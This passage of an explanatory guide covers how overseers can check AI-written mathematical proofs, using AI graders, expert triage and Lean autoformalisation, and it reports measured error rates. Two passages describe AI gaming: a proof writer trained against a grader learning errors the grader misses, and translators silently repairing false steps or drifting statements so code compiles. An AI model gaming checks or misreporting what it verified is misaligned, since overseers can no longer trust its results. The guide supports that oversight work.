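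> 3. By the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, the primes in *ab* are exactly those in *a* together with those in *b*.
> 4. Hence each prime appears an even number of times in *a* and an even number of times in *b*.
> 5. A number in which every prime appears an even number of times is a perfect square, so *a* and *b* are both perfect squares.

The restated claim covers every pair of positive whole numbers whose product is a square, including equal numbers and numbers that share a factor.

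A reader who believes the claim might test it with 4 × 9 = 36 and 9 × 25 = 225. These examples can't disprove the claim because 4, 9 and 25 are already perfect squares. Multiplying a number by itself is a better test. The product of 2 × 2 is 4, which is a perfect square, but 2 is not, so the claim is false.

An overseer who only wanted to know whether the claim is true can stop there, but one who hopes to rescue it needs to find the faulty step. The proof cites a real theorem, the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, which states that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. The theorem supports step 3, and steps 1, 2 and 5 are also correct. Confirming four of the five steps could easily make a reader more confident in the proof, as confirming correct details may have done for the freelancers.

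Step 4 needs the unstated premise that a prime appearing an even number of times in a product must appear an even number of times in each factor. This premise is false. If a prime appears *r* times in *a* and *s* times in *b*, step 2 establishes that *r* + *s* is even, but *r* and *s* could both be odd. In 2 × 2, for example, both are 1.

If *r* and *s* are both odd, the prime divides both *a* and *b*, so we can repair the claim by assuming that *a* and *b* have no common factor greater than 1. Then one of *r* and *s* is always 0, so the other must be even, and step 4 follows.

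The error would have been harder to find if the chatbot had included that condition in the claim and left the five steps unchanged. The claim would then be true, so no test case could refute it, and the citation would still be correct. But step 4 would still lack a reason, because the steps never mention common factors. When a proof never uses one of the conditions in its claim, either the condition is unnecessary or a step depends on it implicitly.

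An overseer outside the field can restate the claim, try cases and look up citations, but will often need a specialist to rebuild the hardest step. The specialist should work in the argument's own field, since one of Weber's mathematicians admitted being inclined to simply believe a published proof in an unfamiliar area. A narrow question, such as whether step 4 follows from step 3, also helps because a specialist can answer it much faster than they can check the whole text.

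## Asking other AI models to check it

An overseer who cannot find a specialist can ask another AI model, which researchers call a grader or judge, whether the argument is correct. A grader answers in minutes and costs little, but in the larger tests published in 2026, graders accepted from 8 to 75 per cent of flawed proofs, depending on the grader and on how hard the proofs were to judge.

### Setting up a grader

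In the simplest setup, a grader receives a problem and a proposed proof and returns a verdict. The overseer can also supply a reference solution (a proof known to be correct) and a marking scheme that states what each part is worth. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues measured how much these help in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026). They planted errors in solutions to the 2025 US mathematical olympiad and compared models' marks for 48 solutions with experts' marks. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts agreed with each other at 0.76. No model scored above 0.53 when it saw only the problem and the solution. The reference solution and marking scheme raised scores by 0.06 on average, but every model still scored below 0.70. Some smaller models did worse with the extra material, apparently because they could not follow the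 reference solution.

An overseer with a proof of a new theorem has no reference solution, so the lower figure is more relevant. More detailed instructions may not make up for the missing solution. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 Pro a general marking scheme and a strict one with instructions to penalise advanced theorems used without proof. The correlation with experts' marks was 0.69 under the general scheme and 0.67 under the strict one. Some drop was likely because the experts had used the general scheme, but the grader's marks changed surprisingly little.

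A grader that reads the whole proof at once can judge whether the plan works, but it can miss a bad step when the text around it is plausible. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, made a model write out each step in detail and name the earlier statement or published theorem it relies on. If the model could not complete a step, the proof failed. On 21 solutions to First Proof problems, ordinary whole-proof grading caught eight of the ten flawed ones. The step-by-step procedure caught all ten, but the sample is so small that the rate at which it accepts flawed proofs could still be as high as 26 per cent. It also rejected three of the 11 valid proofs, including one that did not state an assumption specialists in that field take for granted.

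Checking an argument in pieces is most useful when the argument is long. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a method in which a model rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checks each module separately. On competition proofs, this method and whole-proof grading each found about 90 per cent of the errors. On 100 research papers with known errors, which are longer and harder, the modular method found significantly more errors than whole-proof grading. Rewriting adds a risk, because the model may repair or distort the argument it is supposed to check.

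A model's verdict can also change between runs, so many researchers ask several times and take the majority. In tests by Ospanov and colleagues, using 16 verdicts instead of one improved agreement with the experts by only about 5 per cent. Having the model defend each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then score the defences helped more. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63, but it needs a reference solution.

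Repeating a check removes chance slips but not mistakes that the model makes every time. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B judge First Proof solutions up to 64 times each. When the cut-off was set to reject no more than 5 per cent of valid solutions, the model caught 35.6 per cent of the flawed ones after 16 votes and the same share after 64.

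A stricter rule is to accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *AdvancedMathBench* to eight runs of a model they had trained to check proofs. The share of flawed proofs accepted fell from 23 to 15 per cent, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81 to 79 per cent. If the eight runs had been independent, fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000 would have passed all of them, so eight runs of one model give far less assurance than eight independent checks would.

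### How often graders accept flawed proofs

An AI grader can pass about the right share of proofs and still accept many flawed ones. Gonzalez and colleagues collected more than 1,300 AI-written proofs for 272 university-level problems and had 48 experts mark them. The experts passed 67.7 per cent. Of the seven AI graders tested, DeepSeek-V3 came closest, passing 72.2 per cent. But in a typical 100 proofs, it passed about 13 of the 32 flawed ones and failed about 8 of the 68 valid ones, so its mistakes largely cancelled out in the overall pass rate. It passed 39.6 per cent of the flawed proofs, compared with 38.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, and 74.8 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, the most lenient. Llama also gave slightly higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

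The results of an earlier test, Google DeepMind's IMO-GradingBench from 2025, also depend on which measure is used. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* cites it as showing that Gemini Deep Think was only 50 per cent accurate at grading olympiad proofs, although the model had reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, cite it as showing that AI marks correlate well with human ones. Both can be true, because correlation measures whether better solutions tend to get higher marks, not whether each mark is right.

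Kong and colleagues tested newer models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7 per cent of the flawed proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62.1 per cent. These proofs were unusually hard to judge because the researchers had selected those on which an AI checker's verdict varied between runs. The rates would probably be lower on an ordinary mixture of proofs.

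Sorani and colleagues tested AI graders on research-level work. Their Ramanujan Challenge, which ran in July and August 2026, asked for proofs of formulas involving constants such as π. Anyone can check such formulas numerically, but the proofs were unpublished. Experts judged 54 of the 137 submitted proofs correct, 30 partial and 53 seriously flawed. Three current models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, then graded the same proofs in two ways. In one, they only read the submission. In the other, a program first ran any accompanying code, and the model reviewed the proof and the code separately, without seeing one while reviewing the other. It then compared the two reviews and gave its verdict.

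Sorani and colleagues report that this pipeline reduced "false positives" on written proofs from 7.1 to 4.9 per cent of all verdicts, including verdicts on correct proofs. Among the 83 partial or flawed proofs, the rate fell from about 12 to about 8 per cent. But the pipeline also increased the share of correct proofs that the models marked down, from 28 to 36 per cent, and overall agreement with the experts fell from 66 to 63 per cent.

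An overseer who mainly fears accepting a flawed proof might still prefer the pipeline, although the gain is small. Of the proofs the models called correct, about 80 per cent were correct without the pipeline and 84 per cent with it. The pipeline helped more with the code, where false acceptance fell from about 30 to 15 per cent. The expert verdicts are not fully independent evidence, because the experts also consulted AI-written summaries and usually only one expert judged each part.

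| Test | Grader | Valid proofs rejected (%) | Flawed proofs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 40 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | GPT-5.2 Pro | about 9 | 38 |
| Kong and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 27 |
| Kong and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 | 29 |
| Kong and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 |
| Kong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 | 62 |
| Sorani and colleagues | Three current models, reading only | 28 | 12 |
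| Sorani and colleagues | The same models with the pipeline | 36 | 8 |

Within each test, the graders that accepted fewer flawed proofs usually rejected more valid ones too. Comparisons between tests mean little because the proofs differ so much. Sorani and colleagues also let graders answer "partial", so an uncertain grader could choose that instead of accepting the proof.

Some researchers instead report how many accepted proofs turn out to be correct. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test on research-level computer science, a proof passes if at least two of three GPT-5.5 runs accept it. One of the researchers checked ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. That is encouraging, but the result also depends on how many of the submitted proofs were correct to begin with.

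### Why a reported flaw is easier to trust

If a grader reports a flaw, the overseer can check it, but if the grader reports none, the overseer has nothing specific to check and must rely on the grader's track record.

The mathematician Alonso Castillo-Ramirez reports in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that he had AI examine a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest over several months. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself. Some were theorems that have counterexamples. Another was in a 2023 paper of his own. The proof of one theorem described certain functions wrongly, although the theorem still seems to hold. His co-author had already noticed this.

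Castillo-Ramirez points out that he can confirm in minutes that a lemma fails for *n* = 2, whereas confirming that every proof in a paper is correct could take weeks. Similarly, the product 2 × 2 was enough to refute the false claim about perfect squares. But Castillo-Ramirez doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. All five of its flags were correct, which is good evidence that its flags are reliable but not evidence of how often it accepts flawed proofs.

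Nie and colleagues got a similar result when they used AI models to review 11 AI-written preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. The models found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived after revision.

Some flags are harder to check. GPT-5.5 rejected 73 per cent of the flawed proofs collected by Kong and colleagues, but it rejected only 55 per cent of them for reasons that matched the experts'. Its explanation was therefore wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections. It also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a serious error.

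Checking a complaint that a step "is not justified" may take a specialist who knows what authors in the field normally leave out. Checking a counterexample to a false statement takes much less expertise. An overseer can make complaints easier to check by requiring the grading model to quote the faulty line, explain why it fails and give a counterexample if there is one.

### Mistakes that the writer and the grader share

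A model checking an argument may accept the same false steps as the model that wrote it, because most models are trained on much the same books, papers and websites, including the mistakes in them. It may also rate writing more highly when it resembles its own, a bias researchers call self-preference.

Training can make the problem worse. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a grader accepts its proofs, and the grader catches every sign error but misses every misapplied theorem. The model will learn to avoid sign errors but not misapplied theorems, so eventually nearly all its flawed proofs will misapply a theorem. The grader will then accept nearly all of those flawed proofs, even if it accepted only 30 per cent of the flawed proofs in an older test. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that training on automated marks could reinforce proofs that only look rigorous, but they did not measure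 the effect. An overseer should therefore avoid using a grader that helped train the model that wrote the proof, although developers often do not say which graders they used.

Several studies have looked directly for errors that models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This happened more often when the models had the same developer or underlying architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. If the link with accuracy continues, graders from different companies may become less independent as they improve.

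*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models tended to make the same errors as two judging systems of a different kind, from different companies. The language models repeated nearly all of one system's confident errors. However, the study used marking schemes rather than proofs, and models can also appear to share an error when human markers follow an unwritten convention.

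The best evidence on proofs comes from Gonzalez and colleagues, who tested whether AI graders gave higher marks to proofs from their own model family after accounting for proof quality. The differences were negligible, between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. If each family had strong blind spots of its own, its graders would have marked that family's flawed proofs too highly. This suggests that using a grader from a different family would have made little difference on those problems. The test doesn't show whether there are errors that every family misses, and the models tested are now about a year old.

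Koren's experiment in economic theory is more encouraging but less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute them, and the pair caught three of its own false claims. But in a separate run that used only Claude, a reviewing stage also rejected one whole part of the work. So the pair may have succeeded because a model was told to find faults, rather than because that model was a different one.

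Checking an argument with models from two families can still miss a mistake. Nie and colleagues describe one in a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, that was missed by human readers and by 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. A more structured search for errors eventually found it.

Using a grader from another model family is cheap and probably worthwhile, but no study described here measures how many more flawed proofs it catches. Until one does, an overseer should not multiply the two graders' error rates as if their mistakes were independent.

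### Dividing scarce expert time

The search that found the mistake about the Manin constant is part of a method by Nie and colleagues. They designed it for the common situation where AI produces many candidate solutions, few are correct, and experts cannot read them all. They assume that an expert will read whatever passes the AI check, so a flawed solution that passes wastes only the expert's time, while a valid one that the check rejects may be lost. The method therefore rejects as many flawed solutions as possible while limiting the share of valid ones it rejects, for example to 5 per cent.

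The method uses separate model calls to find errors and to judge them. One call looks for possible errors in the whole solution, in each half and in each quarter. For each proposed error, 16 more calls, each given the full solution, classify the error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's score is the largest number of "serious" votes for any one error. If the score reaches a chosen cut-off, the method rejects the solution.

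This assumes that judging a specific objection is easier than searching a long text for one. In a test on First Proof solutions, GPT-OSS 120B had a 68 per cent chance of giving a bad solution a worse score than a good one. When it scored proposed errors instead of whole solutions, the chance was 90 per cent. But another AI model decided which proposed errors were real, so the 90 per cent figure may be too high.

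The method's value to an expert depends on three shares. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *r* the share of flawed candidates that the check rejects, and *v* the share of valid candidates that it rejects. For each valid solution found, the expert has to read on average

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *v*))

solutions.

Suppose that 20 of 400 candidate solutions are valid, and that each version of the check below rejects 5 per cent of valid solutions, so it keeps 19 of the 20. Nie and colleagues measured the values of *r* with GPT-OSS 120B on First Proof solutions.

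| Check | Flawed solutions rejected | Solutions to read | Readings per valid solution found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 400 | 20 |
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 36% | 263 | 13.8 |
| Separate search and judgement | 58% | 179 | 9.4 |

These rates are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same solutions they measured it on. They also ran a fairer test on problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They used 100 other solutions known to be valid to set a cut-off that, with 90 per cent confidence, would reject at most 5 per cent of valid solutions. On new problems, the method rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 flawed ones. Simple voting, with its cut-off set the same way, rejected nothing, because at least two of the 100 valid solutions had received all 16 votes for rejection.

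The 5 per cent guarantee holds only if the new solutions resemble those used to set the cut-off. A cut-off based on competition problems could reject many more valid proofs in an unfamiliar research field. The guarantee also covers only valid solutions, so it doesn't limit how many flawed ones pass, and 13 of the 58 did. An overseer who plans to act on a proof without expert review needs a guarantee that limits false acceptances instead, and has to set the cut-off using proofs known to be flawed, preferably ones by the same writer.

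Objections are easier to check than whole solutions, which suggests how to divide the expert's time. In the example, the method rejects 221 solutions, each because of a specific objection. If each of these decisive objections takes ten minutes to check, the expert can check them all in about 37 hours and may recover the valid solution among those rejected. Reading the 179 solutions that passed could take months. If there isn't time to read them all, the expert should start with those whose worst proposed error received the fewest votes.

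An overseer with only one argument to check can divide the work in the same way. One model lists possible errors in the whole text and in each part, and a model from another family judges each of them with the full text in view. The expert looks first at the errors the second model confirms. If it confirms none, close reading is most useful where graders tend to fail. Of the 112 flawed proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in the test by Kong and colleagues, 74 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 25 were incomplete or referred wrongly to earlier steps.

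## Translating the argument into a formal language

A person or an AI grader may accept an unjustified step because it sounds plausible. A proof assistant won't, but it can check only arguments written in its own formal language, so someone has to translate the prose first. When an AI system does this, researchers call it autoformalisation. If the translation contains a mistake, the overseer may end up with a valid proof of a different statement from the one in the original argument.

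### From prose to code

The chatbot claimed that *p*² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime *p* greater than 3. To state this in Lean, an AI system first needs definitions of the terms. Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts review, already defines "prime" and "divides", but a research paper often needs definitions that nobody has written in Lean yet. The system then writes the formal statement, roughly "for every natural number *p*, if *p* is prime and *p* > 3, then 24 divides *p*² − 1". It can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. At this stage Lean checks only that the statement is well formed.

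Next the system writes a proof and runs Lean. If a step fails, Lean reports where, and the system revises the code until it compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it without errors.

This loop rewards anything that compiles, so a system that may edit the statement can drift from the original claim. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, had GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without their proofs. With no tools, 54 translations compiled, and two AI judges from different companies accepted 45 as faithful. When GPT-5.2 could run Lean and read the error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but the number that compiled but were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76.

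Xena gives an example of a bad statement that compiles. Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is at least 3, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A natural attempt to write this in Lean is:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ℕ means the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement but won't accept any proof of it. An AI system could disprove it in a line or two, and a careless reader might then believe that Lean had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

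A formal statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous than a false one, because its proof will compile and nothing will look wrong. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. A faithful version says that some point *x* in the set satisfies *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y* in the set, and requires the set to contain at least one point. Leaving out that requirement makes the statement false. Changing the order to say that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) makes it trivial, because *x* can be *y*. An overseer therefore has to judge whether the statement is faithful before giving any weight to the proof.

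### Certifying the theorem or certifying the text

Even with a perfect formal statement, an overseer may want formalisation to establish either that the theorem is true or that the written argument is correct. Any valid proof will do for the first, but for the second the formal proof has to follow the text. Lean doesn't test whether it does. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

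Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show the difference with a small example. Let *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1. The claim is that *p*(*x*) is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof says that −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so that

*p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)²,

and that both factors are nonnegative when *x* ≥ −1. The factorisation is wrong, as *x* = 0 shows: the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The factor *x* − 1 is also negative whenever *x* is less than 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and both of its factors really are nonnegative in that range.

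When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof, it found the correct roots and returned a proof that compiled. Lean confirmed that the theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong. The same could easily happen with the chatbot's argument about primes. A translator could replace 4 and 6 with 8 and 3 in the last step, and Lean's acceptance of that proof would not be evidence that the original text is correct.

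Their main case is OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can break down in finite time under a suitable outside force, and published a long paper along with Lean code. One lemma in the paper concerns an operation, written *N*⁻¹, that recovers a function from its rate of change in one fixed direction. If ‖*F*‖ᵣ is the largest size that *F* and its derivatives up to order *r* ever reach, the paper's bound is

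‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄,

where *C*ₘ does not depend on *F*. The closest Lean result has *m* + 5 in place of *m* + 4. It is weaker, because whoever uses it must control one more derivative of *F*. The difference comes from the method. The written proof adds up an infinite series whose terms shrink like the third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses a series with the fourth power. Bastounis and colleagues also found a bound on the fluid's pressure for which both the formula and the argument differ.

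None of this casts doubt on the theorem. OpenAI took the final formal statement from a public collection run by Google DeepMind. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes the collection, OpenAI changed only technical details such as notation. The Lean proof reaches that statement using its own weaker lemma. Lean has not certified the paper's text, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative bound elsewhere has to check the written proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues ask that the text go through the same peer review as any other proof, though they don't claim that it is wrong.

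They also warn that formalisation may give no confidence in a written argument. That warning fits the cubic, where the decisive step was wrong, but it would be too pessimistic for a long paper in which most lemmas have matching formal versions, because a reader could then concentrate on the passages where the text and code differ. AI can help find those passages. When asked to look for mistranslations in the lemma about *N*⁻¹, GPT-6 Astra found the extra derivative in under four minutes, though the researchers describe checking such findings by hand as delicate and very slow.

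People also depart from the text when they formalise a proof. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, describes a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's proof about the densest packing of spheres. The team replaced one highly technical passage with a more direct argument because it was easier to formalise. But formalisation can also test a doubtful written proof. Lee gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 and volunteers finished in July 2022.

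A translation tests a text in this way only if it follows the text closely. *AIProver* (2026) describes a translation system with a checklist for this. Each intermediate lemma of the written proof must appear in Lean with a matching statement, and the main proof must use it where the original does. If the original uses contradiction or splits into cases, the translation must too. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* reports that researchers who translated proofs from Euclid's *Elements* sentence by sentence found gaps in the *Elements* and its translations, including a reference to the wrong proposition.

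An AI translator may correct an error in an argument instead of translating it faithfully, because training has usually rewarded it for producing statements that can be proved. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 reasoning steps from correct solutions, had GPT-5.2 alter each one to make it false, and gave the altered steps to eight translators. If Lean could then prove the translation of a false step, the translator had silently corrected it. All four models specially trained for translation did this often, and the one that handled correct steps best did it most often. The other four, which were larger general models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less.

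One correction was especially hard to see. A step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed its result from 45 to 51. The translator declared *x* to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion followed from the impossible premise, including the wrong one. An overseer who formalises an argument to find its errors should therefore plant a few false steps first and check whether they are still errors after translation.

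### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translating definitions that may not define anything. In their summary, faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

Suppose a textbook gives an infinite numbered list of polynomial equations, each containing a number *n* and at least nine unknowns. The author picks equation number *e* and lets *n*ₑ be the smallest *n* for which that equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets *r*ₑ = 1/(*n*ₑ + 1) and remarks that (*r*ₑ + 1)² = *r*ₑ² + 2*r*ₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, neither *n*ₑ nor *r*ₑ exists. The researchers argue that a faithful translator must refuse to translate the remark in that case, so it has to determine whether *r*ₑ exists.

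The halting problem is to decide whether a computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program. Deciding whether an equation has no solution for one value of *n* can be just as hard, because a search for solutions never ends if there are none. Deciding whether there is any such *n* involves infinitely many of these questions. The theorem is that no algorithm can do this for every *e*, even if it can look up the answer to any instance of the halting problem. More elaborate definitions increase the difficulty further, without limit.

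This result rules out a translator that always answers correctly, with either a faithful translation or a refusal. It does not apply to a translator that may say "I can't tell". It also does not show that any particular text is hard to translate, since the proof relies on an infinite family of definitions built to be difficult. Human translators face the same limit. No algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic either, but people and AI systems still prove theorems.

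In practice, ordinary papers usually prove that an object exists before using it. If a paper doesn't, a translator can make "*r*ₑ exists" an explicit condition of the formal statement and leave the author to prove it. This changes the text, but it does so openly, and the overseer can see what remains to be shown.

Most ambiguities that cause trouble in ordinary texts are of another kind, such as whether "natural number" includes 0. A translator can resolve these by checking the textbook or asking the author, without unlimited computation.

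But the example does reveal a hazard in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues translate the remark for the equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *n*. This equation has a solution for every *n*, for instance *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so *r*ₑ does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets *n*ₑ to 0 and *r*ₑ to 1, and the proof compiles.

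Lean has many conventions like this, which give every expression a value. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, list several: 2/0 is 0, the square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 among the natural numbers. Zhang and colleagues give a case where such a convention makes the translated theorem false. The textbook theorem is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity.

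### How often formal statements miss their target

The measured rate depends heavily on the translator and on who did the checking.

| Source | Statements | Judges | Missed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Textbook statements, GPT-5.2 with tools | AI judges, then people | At least 54 of 198 that compiled |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same, GPT-6 Astra without tools | AI | At least 1 of 214 that compiled |
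| Zhang and colleagues | The same, Claude Opus 5.5 without tools | AI | At least 3 of 218 that compiled |
| *Formal Conjectures* | Sample from a reviewed collection | People and AI | At least 14 of 100 |
| Xena | OpenAI's October 2026 release | Not stated | About 38 of 290 |

The newest models appear to translate far better than GPT-5.2, but their error figures count only errors among translations that GPT-5.2, the sole judge, had rejected. Nobody reviewed the translations it accepted. The textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 5.5 also helped review its own translations.

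The 14 faulty statements in *Formal Conjectures* had already passed review by people who knew both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard to prove as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, the kind of error that could lead an overseer to accept a theorem nobody has proved. Contributors have fixed 291 faulty statements in the collection, which now holds 7,559.

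Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five widely used test sets and their later versions. They found 398 faults that a machine could confirm, such as a statement with a counterexample or premises that contradict one another. The same problem can appear in several versions, so this count is not an error rate.

Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. This is a different problem from mistranslating the theorem. One paper claims to prove, without restrictions, Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4, an impressive but lesser result. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and Xena suspects that some formalisations were unfinished at release. An overseer who is told that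 a paper comes with a Lean proof still has to check what the code proves. For many of the other papers, nobody has yet systematically compared the Lean statements with those in the paper, though Xena sees no reason to expect failures.

### When the statement is thousands of lines long

For a theorem such as Fermat's, a mathematician who knows Lean can check the statement in a minute. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions, and a mistake in any definition changes the meaning of the theorem.

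The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes one sentence to state in a textbook. Xena describes a proposed Lean version that needs over 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib just to state the conjecture, because Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects involved.

In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

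According to Xena, Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the formal statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof could compile. But a proof would not expose a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for this.

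The risk is much lower where definitions are simple. Partly for this reason, *OEIS Open* (2026) tests AI systems on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The conjectures are mostly stated using integers and elementary operations, so there are few definitions to get wrong.

### Checking a statement

The basic check is for an expert to read the final statement and every definition it uses, down to Mathlib. The expert should look for missing conditions, the wrong kind of number, "for all" and "there exists" in the wrong order, and Lean's default values. Experts can still miss errors, and *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. An expert-curated collection had translated a textbook exercise about vector spaces over the real or complex numbers for the complex numbers only, and other experts corrected it later. When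 Zhang and colleagues had three people judge 59 translations, each pair of judges agreed on between 76 and 91 per cent of them.

AI systems can help with the reading, but not replace it. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 460 pairs of informal and formal statements. GPT-6 Astra told faithful statements from unfaithful ones with an average accuracy of 93 per cent across the two groups. But it found every fault in only 34 per cent of the faulty statements, and in 4.5 per cent of those with two or more faults. An overseer who repairs a reported fault should therefore have the whole statement checked again.

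The model also needs the surrounding text. The researchers removed the context from 85 pairs so that nobody could tell whether the translation was faithful. GPT-6 Astra recognised this in only 28 per cent of cases and chose its own interpretation in the rest.

Relying on AI alone can go badly wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and that other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. For one book, the project claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, as saying that he could not find one of these without a fatal error.

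As a second check, a non-specialist can have the statement translated back into prose, which takes little effort. The overseer gives a different model the Lean statement and its definitions, without the original text, and asks what the statement means, including in extreme cases. For the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the answer should mention that *a*, *b* and *c* may be 0. The overseer should first remove comments and revealing names such as "FermatsLastTheorem", because a model that recognises a famous theorem may recite its usual wording. Bastounis and colleagues point out that the return translation can also be wrong, so a match with the original text is only moderate evidence that the Lean statement is faithful.

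Test cases can check a translation without relying on anyone's reading of it. A program can substitute small values, including 0 and 1, and look for a counterexample, which would have caught the Fermat error immediately. It can also look for a contradiction among the premises, which would have caught the impossible equation 3ˣ = 5. The Google DeepMind collection contains 2,144 test statements for this purpose, most of them with proofs.

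A related check is to prove consequences that should follow from the formal statement. The theorem about maxima should imply that *x*(1 − *x*) has a largest value between 0 and 1. The faithful version implies this immediately, but the version with the reversed order implies nothing useful. Trying to disprove the statement is just as informative. *Formal Conjectures* reports that Google DeepMind regularly runs its theorem-proving system AlphaProof on the collection, trying to both prove and disprove the statements, and that the results mainly expose faulty ones. A surprisingly short proof of a hard conjecture is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement.

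An overseer can also commission two independent formalisations and have Lean prove that each implies the other. In logic, any two true statements imply each other, so the method Zhang and colleagues used requires each proof to make real use of the other statement. It established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations. The other 70 may also be equivalent, since the search for proofs was limited. *SemantEq* (2026) describes a newer method for the same task. Two translations can still share a mistake, particularly if similar models wrote them or the original text was unclear.

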